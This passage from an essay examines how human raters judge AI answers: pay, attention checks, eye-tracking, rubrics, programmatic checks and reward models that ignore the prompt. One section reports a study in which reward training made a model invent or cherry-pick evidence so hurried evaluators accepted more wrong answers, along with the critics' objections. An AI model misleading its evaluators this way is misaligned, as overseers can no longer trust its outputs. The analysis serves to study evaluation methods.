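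Some of Google's ratings have come from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, GlobalLogic at first paid its "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and later hired others through third parties for $18 to $22. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that some people reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked very fast.

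Outsiders have difficulty learning more about this work. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the number is not public, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Fortune (2025) reports a labour complaint alleging that workers were illegally silenced about pay. A team lead among the super raters said GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions.

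The way a project pays raters may matter as much as the amount. At 30 pence a pair, a rater who takes 83 seconds per pair earns £13 an hour, one who takes 40 seconds earns £27, and one who takes three minutes earns £6. The developer pays the same for each label and usually can't tell which rater checked the prompt. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but a strict deadline can restore it.

Paying more for correct answers may not help much either, since money made Speckmann and Unkelbach's students more cautious but no better at detecting faulty questions.

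### Prompts that a rater doesn't understand

Raters also need to understand the prompt well enough to compare an answer with it. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for GlobalLogic's raters. Raters were previously supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they were not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note what they didn't know. They could still skip a task if it was missing a large part of the information or contained harmful content that required special consent.

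One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

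This may be a reasonable way to collect opinions about formatting, which a rater can judge without understanding the prompt. It works less well for checking that an answer addresses the prompt, because the part the rater doesn't understand may be the one that matters. Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen with "renal impairment" and the answer discusses liver disease. A rater who doesn't know that "renal" means "of the kidneys" could find the answer relevant and well organised. Google could discount the rating because of the rater's note, if it uses the notes that way.

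### What attention checks catch

Developers can't watch every rater, so they often plant attention checks, which are items with a known correct response. In an early example, Bak and Oh (2020) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to judge replies in 300 Twitter conversations for *Speaker Sensitive Response Evaluation Model*. Each worker rated 40 replies on two five-point scales, one for how appropriate the reply was and one for how on-topic it was. They used the appropriateness scores as their data and the on-topic question to filter out workers who answered at random. Of 287 workers, they kept the 150 who passed all their tests.

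Almost half of the workers (48%) failed at least one test. Some of them may have been reading but made one mistake, so this figure is not an estimate of how many answered at random. The 150 who remained had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, which is fairly high agreement for this kind of judgement.

A simple example shows what such a filter can and can't do. Suppose that 20 out of 100 raters choose at random, 40 read only enough to learn the subject of each text, and 40 compare the answers carefully with the prompt. The developer gives everyone four pairs in which one answer is about something completely unrelated. A rater who chooses at random passes all four with probability

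$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

so about one of the 20 gets through. The other 80 all pass. The developer has removed nearly everyone who wasn't reading, but half of the remaining raters still check only the subject. Adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove them, because knowing the subject is always enough to pass.

A check built from a neighbouring question could identify these raters, but it would be harder to use fairly. In one of Bak and Oh's conversations, someone asks what to do tonight and a friend suggests a film. Five people gave the reply "Enjoy your concert" an average score of 1, the lowest possible. "The weather is no good for walking", which ignores the film but suits a conversation about going out, averaged 2.6. A worker could read everything and still find that reply tolerable.

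Workers can lose pay for failing a check, so developers have a reason to use indisputable mismatches between prompt and answer. Dagens PS mentions one worker who lost access to an account, with $3,000 of work unpaid, after being accused of cheating, which the worker denied.

### Where raters look

Eye-tracking can show whether raters look at what they are rating. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded Mechanical Turk workers through their webcams. The workers chose topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked language models at least three questions about each. They then scored single answers or compared two side by side. Software estimated their gaze position on the screen about ten times a second.

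The researchers required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which could leave as little as 30 seconds to type each question, read the answers and rate them. An average reader gets through about 119 words in 30 seconds. Many workers probably took longer than the minimum.

Workers looked more at the early part of an answer than at the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but they moved through long answers more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Raters could therefore miss it when an answer starts by repeating the question and then drifts to another one, or breaks a condition in the prompt in its last paragraph.

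Chang and colleagues grouped workers by similar reading patterns and found that some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so some workers who appeared not to read may have looked at the text without the software registering it.

The researchers had already flagged 39 of 83 workers because too little of their recorded gaze fell on the answers or because they had viewed too little of the text. They then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or vague. These 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks. To take part, workers had needed Amazon's "master" status or, later, at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, but a good record evidently didn't guarantee attentive work.

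How people read also helped predict which answer they preferred. Models given only the questions and answers predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that also used gaze and mouse movements. Reading more of an answer may be either a cause or a result of liking it.

These results describe how workers looked at the answers, not at the prompt. The workers had also written the questions, so they had less need to look back at them than someone judging a stranger's prompt would.

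In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues used more precise equipment in a laboratory. Their 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree, compared answers to prompts written by other people. They could skip up to 15 of 45 prompts if they lacked the background knowledge. Participants saw the prompt on its own screen, rated each answer in turn, and then chose between them.

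In this layout, participants could not look back at the prompt while reading an answer, so they had to remember it, like Rogers and Norton's debate listeners. The researchers did find, though, that people read preferred and rejected answers differently. A more direct test would keep the prompt on screen and record how often raters look back at it before choosing. Researchers could then see whether those who look back notice more of the answers that address a similar but different question.

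### Raters who use chatbots

A rater in a hurry can also paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that, according to a spokeswoman, it had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. The article doesn't report how common this was. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent it.

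In the best-known study to measure this, a small one titled *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Raters may have less reason to cheat when they only choose between two answers, since that takes no writing, but projects that ask for written reasons make it more tempting. Chatbots have become much better and more widely used since 2023, so the estimate may be too low for writing tasks today.

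Attention checks are unlikely to catch a rater who uses a chatbot, or a program that does the whole job. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an automated survey-taker he had built with a language model passed 99.8% of attention checks. Programs can pass because the checks are designed to detect people who don't read, and a program processes every word. A developer who removes everyone who fails will therefore remove inattentive people but keep the programs, which will then produce a larger share of the remaining labels.

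A rater who uses a current chatbot might catch mismatches between prompt and answer that a tired person would overlook. But the developer would be paying the price of a human label for a much cheaper machine one. Raters who used the same chatbot would also tend to make the same errors, and the developer could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Judging persuasive answers in three minutes

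Wen and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after the model is trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgement. For one task they hired 35 people through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each item had a long passage, a question, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, which works out to $30 to $60 an hour if they used the full time.

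The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 3,750 words, which would take an average reader almost 16 minutes. The evaluators could therefore search a passage for evidence but not read all of it.

For a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

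The table gives the share of wrong answers and programs that people accepted as correct. It covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
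| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved how often the model was right, and the evaluators didn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and their average time on the programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of the statistics in its argument.

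Other researchers later examined the code and argued that the training was unrealistic. The model received stories cut to 482 tokens, which usually removed the information it needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The critics then reran the version with the reward model trained on Arena votes. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text may therefore not fully explain the original result. The critics reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with people.

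The first author replied that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. He said the team had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics objected that the paper had not mentioned these choices.

The reply is partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can't read 3,750 words. But that person can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The human results remain good evidence that people in a hurry often accept a persuasive wrong answer, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human preferences makes models more misleading.

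Wen and colleagues also measured correctness, not relevance. In the reading task, the model always had to choose one of two possible answers to the question shown, so even a wrong choice could still address that question. It is often easier to check whether an answer addresses a similar but different question, because a rater can compare the answer with a short prompt instead of searching a long passage. The error rate for relevance could therefore be much lower under the same time limit, but it can't be estimated from this experiment.

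## How the rating task is worded and laid out

Raters who have a minute or two to compare each pair of answers can't check everything, and the wording of the task influences what they check first. They can answer "Which answer is better?" by judging style, but they have to check the content to answer "Is the itinerary five days long?" Someone has to write specific questions like the second one, though, and a badly chosen question can mislead even careful raters.

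### What published instructions ask

For the final InstructGPT evaluations, OpenAI told raters to base a single overall preference on whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful included "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", so raters had to consider what the user meant as well as what the prompt said. For most tasks, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but when OpenAI collected the training labels, it had told raters to put helpfulness first. Raters could therefore have ranked a true answer that missed the question below a false one that addressed it when labelling training data, and above it in the final evaluations.

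The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* ranked following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters could call an answer "slightly better" only if both answers followed the instructions equally well and were equally correct. If the answers were tied in every other respect, raters had to prefer the shorter one. These rules discourage raters from rewarding length and polish, but raters can't apply them if they don't notice that an answer ignores a condition in the prompt. Even with this guidance, raters agreed only moderately before filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.489.

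A separate relevance score lets raters judge relevance apart from style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for such a score. The rater gives each answer one mark from 1 to 5 for relevance and another for fluency. Relevance covers the topic, the type of text requested and any explicit instructions. Answering only part of a request or "merely echoing the prompt back" lowers the relevance score. Grammar, elegance and tone don't affect it, and factual accuracy counts only if the prompt requires real or verifiable information.

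The researchers had altered some language models to make their writing sound less like AI, and wanted to know what else had changed. In 20 comparisons, the altered models' texts scored 0.50 points lower than the originals on fluency but the same on average for relevance. An overall preference rating would probably have favoured the originals without showing that the difference was in fluency. The evidence is slight because the only human rater was one of the researchers. Other raters may find it harder to judge fluency and relevance separately. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, marked answers that didn't match the prompt as factually wrong more often than normal ones.

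Developers can also ask yes-or-no questions about whether an answer follows the prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked about the instruction, with the wording "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and about its constraints. Raters filled in these fields and gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers, which gave them a reason to think about the task first. About 26% of the annotated prompts in the reward model's training set contained explicit constraints other than safety ones. But if an answer met three of a prompt's four constraints, a single yes-or-no field couldn't show which one it missed.

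A rubric written for a specific prompt can make raters check whether the answer does what the prompt asks. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 prompts into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One prompt requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half of them positive and half negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. This prompt is split into eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether the summary has two sentences. If even one review has a second sentence, the rater has to answer "no" to the question about review length.

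### One prompt with four conditions

The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* give the example prompt "plan an itinerary for a 5-day trip to Portugal that focuses on surfing". They tell raters to check that the answer is an itinerary, covers five days, is set in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing.

Suppose answer A is an attractive day-by-day table of museums and restaurants in Lisbon and Porto, with one surfing lesson on the fourth day. Answer B is a plain list that gives a beach and a time to surf for each of the five days.

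A rater who skims might choose A because it looks better, and the developer would record only that A won. A rater who noticed that A leaves out surfing would choose B, but the developer would get the same label from someone who chose B because it was shorter. If one rater chose A and another chose B, the developer might attribute the disagreement to taste.

A rubric produces a different record:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
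|---|---|---|
| Is it an itinerary? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover five days? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the whole trip in Portugal? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it include surfing on at least three days? | No | Yes |

A meets three of the four conditions and B meets all four, and the developer can see which condition A dropped.

The difference is greater when both answers fail. Suppose B plans five days of hiking instead. A rater choosing between them will still pick a winner, unless both are so bad that the guidelines allow "neither response is valid". The label won't show that neither answer focuses on surfing. The rubric gives both answers three out of four and shows that they miss the same condition. But it doesn't show which answer is better, so a developer who needs a preference pair would still have to ask raters which one they prefer.

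On Anand and colleagues' relevance scale, a rater might give the original answer A a 4 ("honors most but not all instructions") or a 3 ("misses major parts of the request"), depending on how important the rater thinks surfing is. Either score would indicate a problem with A without identifying it.

The rubric is also more specific than the prompt. The asker said "focuses on surfing", and "at least three days" is one person's interpretation of that phrase. A plan with two full days of surfing and an evening at a surf film might satisfy the asker but fail the rubric.

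Counting conditions can also treat unequal failures as equal. An itinerary with surfing every day in Spain would score three out of four, the same as A, but would be useless to someone who had already booked flights to Lisbon. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* tell raters to give the core instructions more weight. Qin and colleagues give every requirement equal weight. If prompt $i$ has $m_i$ requirements, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the answer meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, a model's score is

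$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

DRFR stands for "decomposed requirements following ratio". The formula pools the requirements from all prompts, so the hotel prompt, which has eight, counts twice as much as the surfing prompt, which has four. A model that met three of the four surfing requirements and all eight hotel requirements would score 11/12, or about 92%, although it had fully satisfied only one of the two prompts.

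### Checklists and human raters

Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches. Three experts in language technology gave each answer from five models an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions. The experts agreed with each other more when they used the questions, particularly on the harder prompts, which averaged 6.3 requirements, compared with 2.7 for the easier ones.

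The wording of the overall scale may explain why experts agreed less when using it. A 3 was for an answer that "lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies", while a 4 allowed slight errors or missing minor details. Two experts could notice the same dropped condition and disagree about whether it was critical or minor. If asked whether the answer met that condition, both would say "no". Agreement improved less on easy prompts, which fits this explanation because those prompts often contained vague requirements. One asked for a "helpful" questionnaire, and raters could still disagree about what "helpful" meant after the prompt was split into questions.

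The order of the tasks may have contributed too. The researchers put the overall scores first so that the questions couldn't influence them, but the experts had then already read and judged every answer by the time they reached the questions. Having half of the experts start with the questions would separate the two effects. The experts might also have agreed on a mistaken reading, since the questions already specified what each prompt required.

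*Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found a similar gain in consistency when people scored summaries of scientific papers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the human scores, the middle half of the results spanned 0.26 for summaries judged part by part, compared with 0.40 for summaries scored directly. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the extra work of judging part by part may not change the answer for a developer who only wants to know which system is best.

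Raters agree more on some checklist items than on others. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people made 2,443 judgements of single checklist items on 100 paired examples, and their kappa was 0.619. They agreed less on subjective criteria, such as whether the tone suited the situation. With the surfing rubric, raters would probably agree more on the number of days than on whether the trip "focuses on" surfing.

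Narrowing the question doesn't necessarily require a long checklist. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), raters saw two pictures and judged only which better matched a text prompt. Weighted kappas between pairs of raters averaged 0.681 but ranged from 0.405 to 0.874, so some raters evidently applied the instruction differently. The study had no group that gave a general preference for comparison, and people may find it easier to check a picture against a description than a long answer against a prompt.

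The main evidence against rubrics is that lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study recovered the intended order of quality much less often with rubrics than with quick comparisons. Removing any one lawyer's judgements left the success rate of the comparisons between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no individual produced the result. The researchers also found no sign that scores bunched near full marks generally explained the rubrics' poorer results.

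This result conflicts less with Qin and colleagues' than it appears to, because the lawyers' answers differed in qualities such as depth and precision. A rubric can be poor at ranking such answers and still catch an itinerary with no surfing. Choosing between answers can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. A developer could therefore ask raters a few yes-or-no questions about whether each answer addresses the prompt, then ask which answer they prefer overall. The rubric studies described here don't test whether answering the questions first would make that preference more accurate.

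### Checklists and LLM judges

LLM judges also seem to do better with smaller questions. In the work on scientific summaries, GPT-4 did far better when it judged a summary part by part than when it gave a direct score. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 was an accurate and cheap judge of their yes-or-no questions, especially when they asked the questions over several turns of a conversation. The LLM judge in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reached kappas of 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700 with the three human raters, about as high as the raters' agreement with each other.

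These gains don't show that the same checklists would help people. Boredom doesn't affect an LLM judge, and software can make it answer every question on a long list. A tired person may tick "yes" to every question without reading. Since most answers meet most conditions, those ticks would usually be right, and the developer might not notice the problem.

### When the rubric is wrong

A poor rubric can mislead even careful raters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two raters experienced in evaluating language models chose between answers to 100 prompts, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by Gemini. With Gemini's rubrics, their accuracy fell to 61.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% with the human rubrics to 54.0% with the generated ones.

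The raters had to follow the rubric they received, so the experiment measures what happens when people apply a bad rubric as instructed. Raters might do better if they could overrule a rubric that seemed to miss the point. Letting them do so would bring back some of the disagreement that rubrics are supposed to remove, but the developer could use their objections to fix the rubric.

People who write rubrics also interpret tasks differently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded at business schools each wrote their own rubric for an assignment and used it to mark a model's solution, before seeing the automated rubric or its grade. They often gave the same solution different partial credit. The differences could come from the rubrics or from how strictly each person marked. Having the graders swap rubrics and mark the solutions again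 would help show which mattered more.

If a rubric's author misreads the prompt, every rater who uses the rubric repeats the mistake. For example, the author might read "Which side effects mean I should stop taking ibuprofen?" as a request for common side effects and write the question "Does the answer list at least five common side effects?" Raters could then all agree on the wrong rating. To prevent such errors, Qin and colleagues had one expert write each prompt with its questions and another check them, and kept only the items on which both agreed. Two experts can still misread a prompt in the same way, particularly if the second sees the questions before forming an opinion. When a user wrote the prompt, the developer could show that user the rubric, but this would be slow.

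Rubrics can also reward literal compliance. An itinerary that put "20 minutes of surfing" at the end of three museum days would pass the surfing question, although it would probably disappoint a surfer. Adding an item such as "Would this suit someone who wants a surfing holiday?" might catch the problem, but raters would probably disagree more on that item than on one about the number of days.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also hide how the parts combine. In an example from *RPC-Bench* (2026), the correct answer to a question is "A, B, C, D, E", and a model replies with A, B, C and D, each repeated three times. Everything in the reply is correct, so precision is 100%, and it includes four of the five items, so recall is 80%. F1, the usual combination of the two, is 2 × 1 × 0.8/1.8, or about 89%, although the reply is plainly padded. *RPC-Bench* uses a broader measure that includes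 brevity. A separate question about repetition would also catch this reply, but rubric authors can't foresee every way an answer might go wrong.

Some requirements in a prompt apply only under certain conditions. If a prompt says to suggest wetsuit hire for a winter trip and sun cream for a summer one, a rubric that requires both will penalise a correct answer. For *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), people divided a chain of tasks into successive steps, and a conditional request into the choice and its possible branches. Raters then saw the prompt, the answer and one scoring question, and judged whether the answer met the requirement in that question. Because they could see the prompt, they had a chance to notice a bad question.

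### Changes to the screen and the procedure

Keeping the prompt beside the answers is probably the easiest change. It takes up some screen space but lets raters check a condition without relying on memory. On-screen text helped Rogers and Norton's viewers identify the question a speaker had dodged, but there seems to be no published experiment that compares ratings of AI answers with the prompt visible and hidden. If a long prompt doesn't fit beside two long answers, the developer could keep the request itself in view and let raters scroll through any attached documents. However, whoever identifies the request could shorten it to "ibuprofen side effects" and leave out the condition that matters.

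Asking raters to restate the request before they see the answers would make them read the prompt and decide what it means, unless they copied it without thinking. A fifteen-word restatement might take half a minute to type, which is a large share of the 83 seconds the whole rating takes. The developer could instead have raters choose between two descriptions, such as "wants to know the common side effects" and "wants to know when to stop taking the drug". This would take a few seconds, but it would alert raters to a distinction they might otherwise have missed. There is little direct evidence for either version. Chang and colleagues used weak summaries of conversations to identify careless workers, but those workers wrote their summaries after rating.

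Some rating tasks end with a written justification. A rater who has to defend a choice may go back and look for reasons, but may also invent them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* required all its raters to justify their preferences, so it can't show whether writing justifications made them more careful.

The project tested whether the written justifications were useful for training. The researchers trained some reward models to write a justification before naming the better answer. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, while models trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The project's best model, which used numerical ratings and preferences instead, scored 94.1. Justifications may still be worth collecting to help people find misread prompts, but these results give no reason to expect them to improve a reward model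 automatically.

Developers can also select or train better raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared applicants' rankings with those of its own researchers and used 75% agreement as a rough minimum. This test selects people who share the researchers' standards, including any tendency to overlook conditions in the prompt that an answer ignores. Qin and colleagues found that experts were more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers, but slower and more expensive. Clear instructions may be cheaper. In OpenAI's voluntary survey, all 19 raters who replied agreed that the instructions had made the task clear, though raters don't always know when they have misunderstood instructions.

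AI assistance can reduce how much material raters have to search. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), raters compared answers to questions about long videos. A language model found the moments in the videos that corresponded to each part of the question and each sentence of the answers. The interface also underlined the differences between the two answers, and raters could turn the underlining off. Three people judged each pair. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.781, and 93.0% of their ratings favoured the answer the researchers intended to win.

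Each rating still took a median of 7 to 11 minutes, depending on the worker. At the average pay of $8.23 an hour, that is about $1 to $1.50 per rating, or $3 to $4.50 for three people to judge a pair, before the cost of running the model. The researchers report no comparison with unaided raters, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the assistance. The answers also differed only slightly in wording, which makes underlining especially useful.

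Underlining helps when only one of two itineraries includes surfing, because it draws the rater's attention to the beaches. If both omit surfing, nothing on the screen shows the omission. Finding evidence for each part of the question could help, provided the model divides the question correctly. If it leaves out a condition, all the raters who rely on it may miss the same failure. Anand and colleagues avoided this risk by forbidding AI assistants, search engines and grammar checkers, because they wanted a human judgement independent of their LLM judge.

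### Conditions that a program can check

A short program can check some conditions without a rater. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, IFEval. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more of 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a word limit, a required number of bullet points, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Once the program is written, each check takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time.

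The program can still be wrong. If a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last five words in bold, a strict check may fail the answer because it finds asterisks in the text. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, which tests eight versions of each answer, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The answer passes if any version follows the instruction.

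The loose check can instead pass answers that break an instruction. If the limit is 50 words, a 58-word answer with a ten-word opening line passes, because the answer has only 48 words without that line. The researchers therefore report both scores. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual instructions under the strict check and 85.4% under the loose one. It met every checkable instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one.

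Zhou and colleagues chose instructions that a program could verify and left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. A program could count the days in the Portuguese itinerary and search for the word "surfing", but the search would also count "no surfing today, so visit the tile museum" as a match.

An answer can get a perfect score on IFEval without being on topic. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered with the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit. Zhou and colleagues print an answer that names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but a 200-word cake recipe would also pass. Developers can leave the word count to the program and have raters focus on whether the answer is about the ice rink and gives all three details.

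## What reward models learn about the prompt

A reward model can learn to ignore the prompt even if the raters who labeled its training data checked every answer against the prompt. This can happen when both answers in a pair address the prompt, as they usually do. The raters then choose based on something else, such as clarity or length, and the reward model may be able to predict their choice from the answers alone.

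### How relevance drops out of the formula

Suppose that a reward model's score has two parts:

$$r(x, y) = s(y) + k \cdot m(x, y)$$

The first part, $s(y)$, is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer's length, polish and other features that don't change with the prompt. In the second part, $m(x, y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ addresses prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ is the number of points the model adds for addressing the prompt. If $k$ is 0, an answer gets the same score whatever the user asked.

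The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, which is

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = s(y_1) - s(y_2) + k\,[m(x, y_1) - m(x, y_2)]$$

When both answers address the prompt, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so $k$ has no effect. A model with $k = 0$ and a model with $k = 100$ make the same predictions and receive the same penalties. Collecting more labels or hiring more careful raters for such pairs can't show which model is better. Training adjusts $k$ only when a change would reduce the penalty, so on these pairs $k$ stays roughly where it started.

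The two models differ once an answer to another question turns up. Take a polished answer that doesn't address the prompt, with $s = 2.0$, and a plain one that does, with $s = 1.2$:

| $k$ | Score of the plain matching answer | Score of the polished mismatch | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
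| 3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.90 |

The model predicts a 0.69 probability that raters will prefer the mismatched answer when $k = 0$, and a 0.90 probability that they will prefer the matching answer when $k = 3$.

If the training data do include such pairs, the raters' choices determine $k$. If only 60% of raters choose the matching answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so $k$ must be about 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The matching answer still gets the higher score, but a slightly more polished mismatch, with $s = 2.5$, would beat it. If 97% of raters favoured the matching answer, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did when they saw planted distractors, $k$ would be about 4.3, and a mismatch would need an $s$ of about 5.5 to win.

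Real preference data contain more information about the prompt than this formula allows. An answer can address only part of a prompt, like the Portuguese itinerary that met three of four conditions. When one answer drops a condition, the other doesn't, and raters notice the difference, $k$ no longer cancels. Whether an answer is correct also depends on what the user asked. The formula therefore shows that a reward model can fit some labels perfectly without using the prompt, but it doesn't show that reward models generally do so.

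In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about ordinary training pairs, in which both answers are on topic. They also describe a problem that remains when relevance varies. If the answer that better meets the prompt is always longer, no one can tell from the labels whether raters rewarded relevance or length. Partial overlap matters too. If 80% of chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, a model that always picks the longer answer will predict 80% of the choices correctly. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, around 60% of chosen answers were longer.

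### Taking the question away

Researchers can delete the prompt to test how much a reward model uses it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to reward models for mathematics. Developers had trained these models to estimate whether a solution is correct, using solutions marked right or wrong rather than human preferences. The experiment therefore provides evidence about reward models in general, but not about raters.

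Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each problem and recorded the reward model's scores. They then altered the input and measured how far each score moved. Deleting the problem moved the scores slightly. Showing a different problem moved them more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones moved them most, especially on simple word problems.

They also tested whether the reward model could still choose good solutions. In Best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

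| Models | No selection | Problem shown | Problem deleted | Different problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of 16, small reward model (1.5 billion parameters) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, best of 16, larger reward model (7 billion) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

In the first row, deleting the problem lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but selection had added only 2.1. Differences this small may also be due to chance. On one of the four problem sets, deleting the problem raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%. In the Llama row, selection added 10.4 points and deleting the problem removed 3.0 of them, so the problem mattered there.

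Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. That would explain why they can manage without the problem, but deleting it might do little harm for two other reasons. First, a written solution often repeats the problem. If it begins "Each of the 12 boxes holds 8 pencils", the reward model still has most of the information it needs. Second, every candidate was an attempt at the same problem, so the problem cancels out of the comparison, as it does in the formula, and a model could choose well by looking for arithmetic errors without checking which problem the solution was for.

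The results with a different problem are harder to fit to the formula. Selection with the Llama model became no better than no selection, but the ranking would not have changed if the reward model had simply taken $k$ points from each candidate for not matching. These reward models evidently compare the solution with the problem when one is present, and a wrong problem makes their rankings worse than a missing one does. A more direct test of relevance would have paired a clumsy solution to the problem shown with an elegant solution to a similar problem.

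### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Developers can keep $k$ from cancelling by adding mismatched pairs to the training data. Liu and colleagues found a way to do this without asking raters for more labels.

Their method starts with ordinary records, each containing a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. For each record, it picks two others at random. Suppose the three prompts ask when to stop taking ibuprofen, for a poem about a goldfish, and for a surfing itinerary. There are now six answers, which make 15 possible pairs under the ibuprofen prompt. Simple rules label all of them:

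- One pair contains both ibuprofen answers, and it keeps the rater's label.
- Eight pairs contain one ibuprofen answer and one borrowed answer, and the ibuprofen answer wins.
- Six pairs contain two borrowed answers, and the label is a tie.

So each original pair yields 14 new ones. In the eight pairs with one borrowed answer, the score gap includes $k$, so the reward model can't fit the labels without using the prompt. An answer's polish can't explain these labels, because the same surfing itinerary wins under its own prompt and loses under the ibuprofen prompt.

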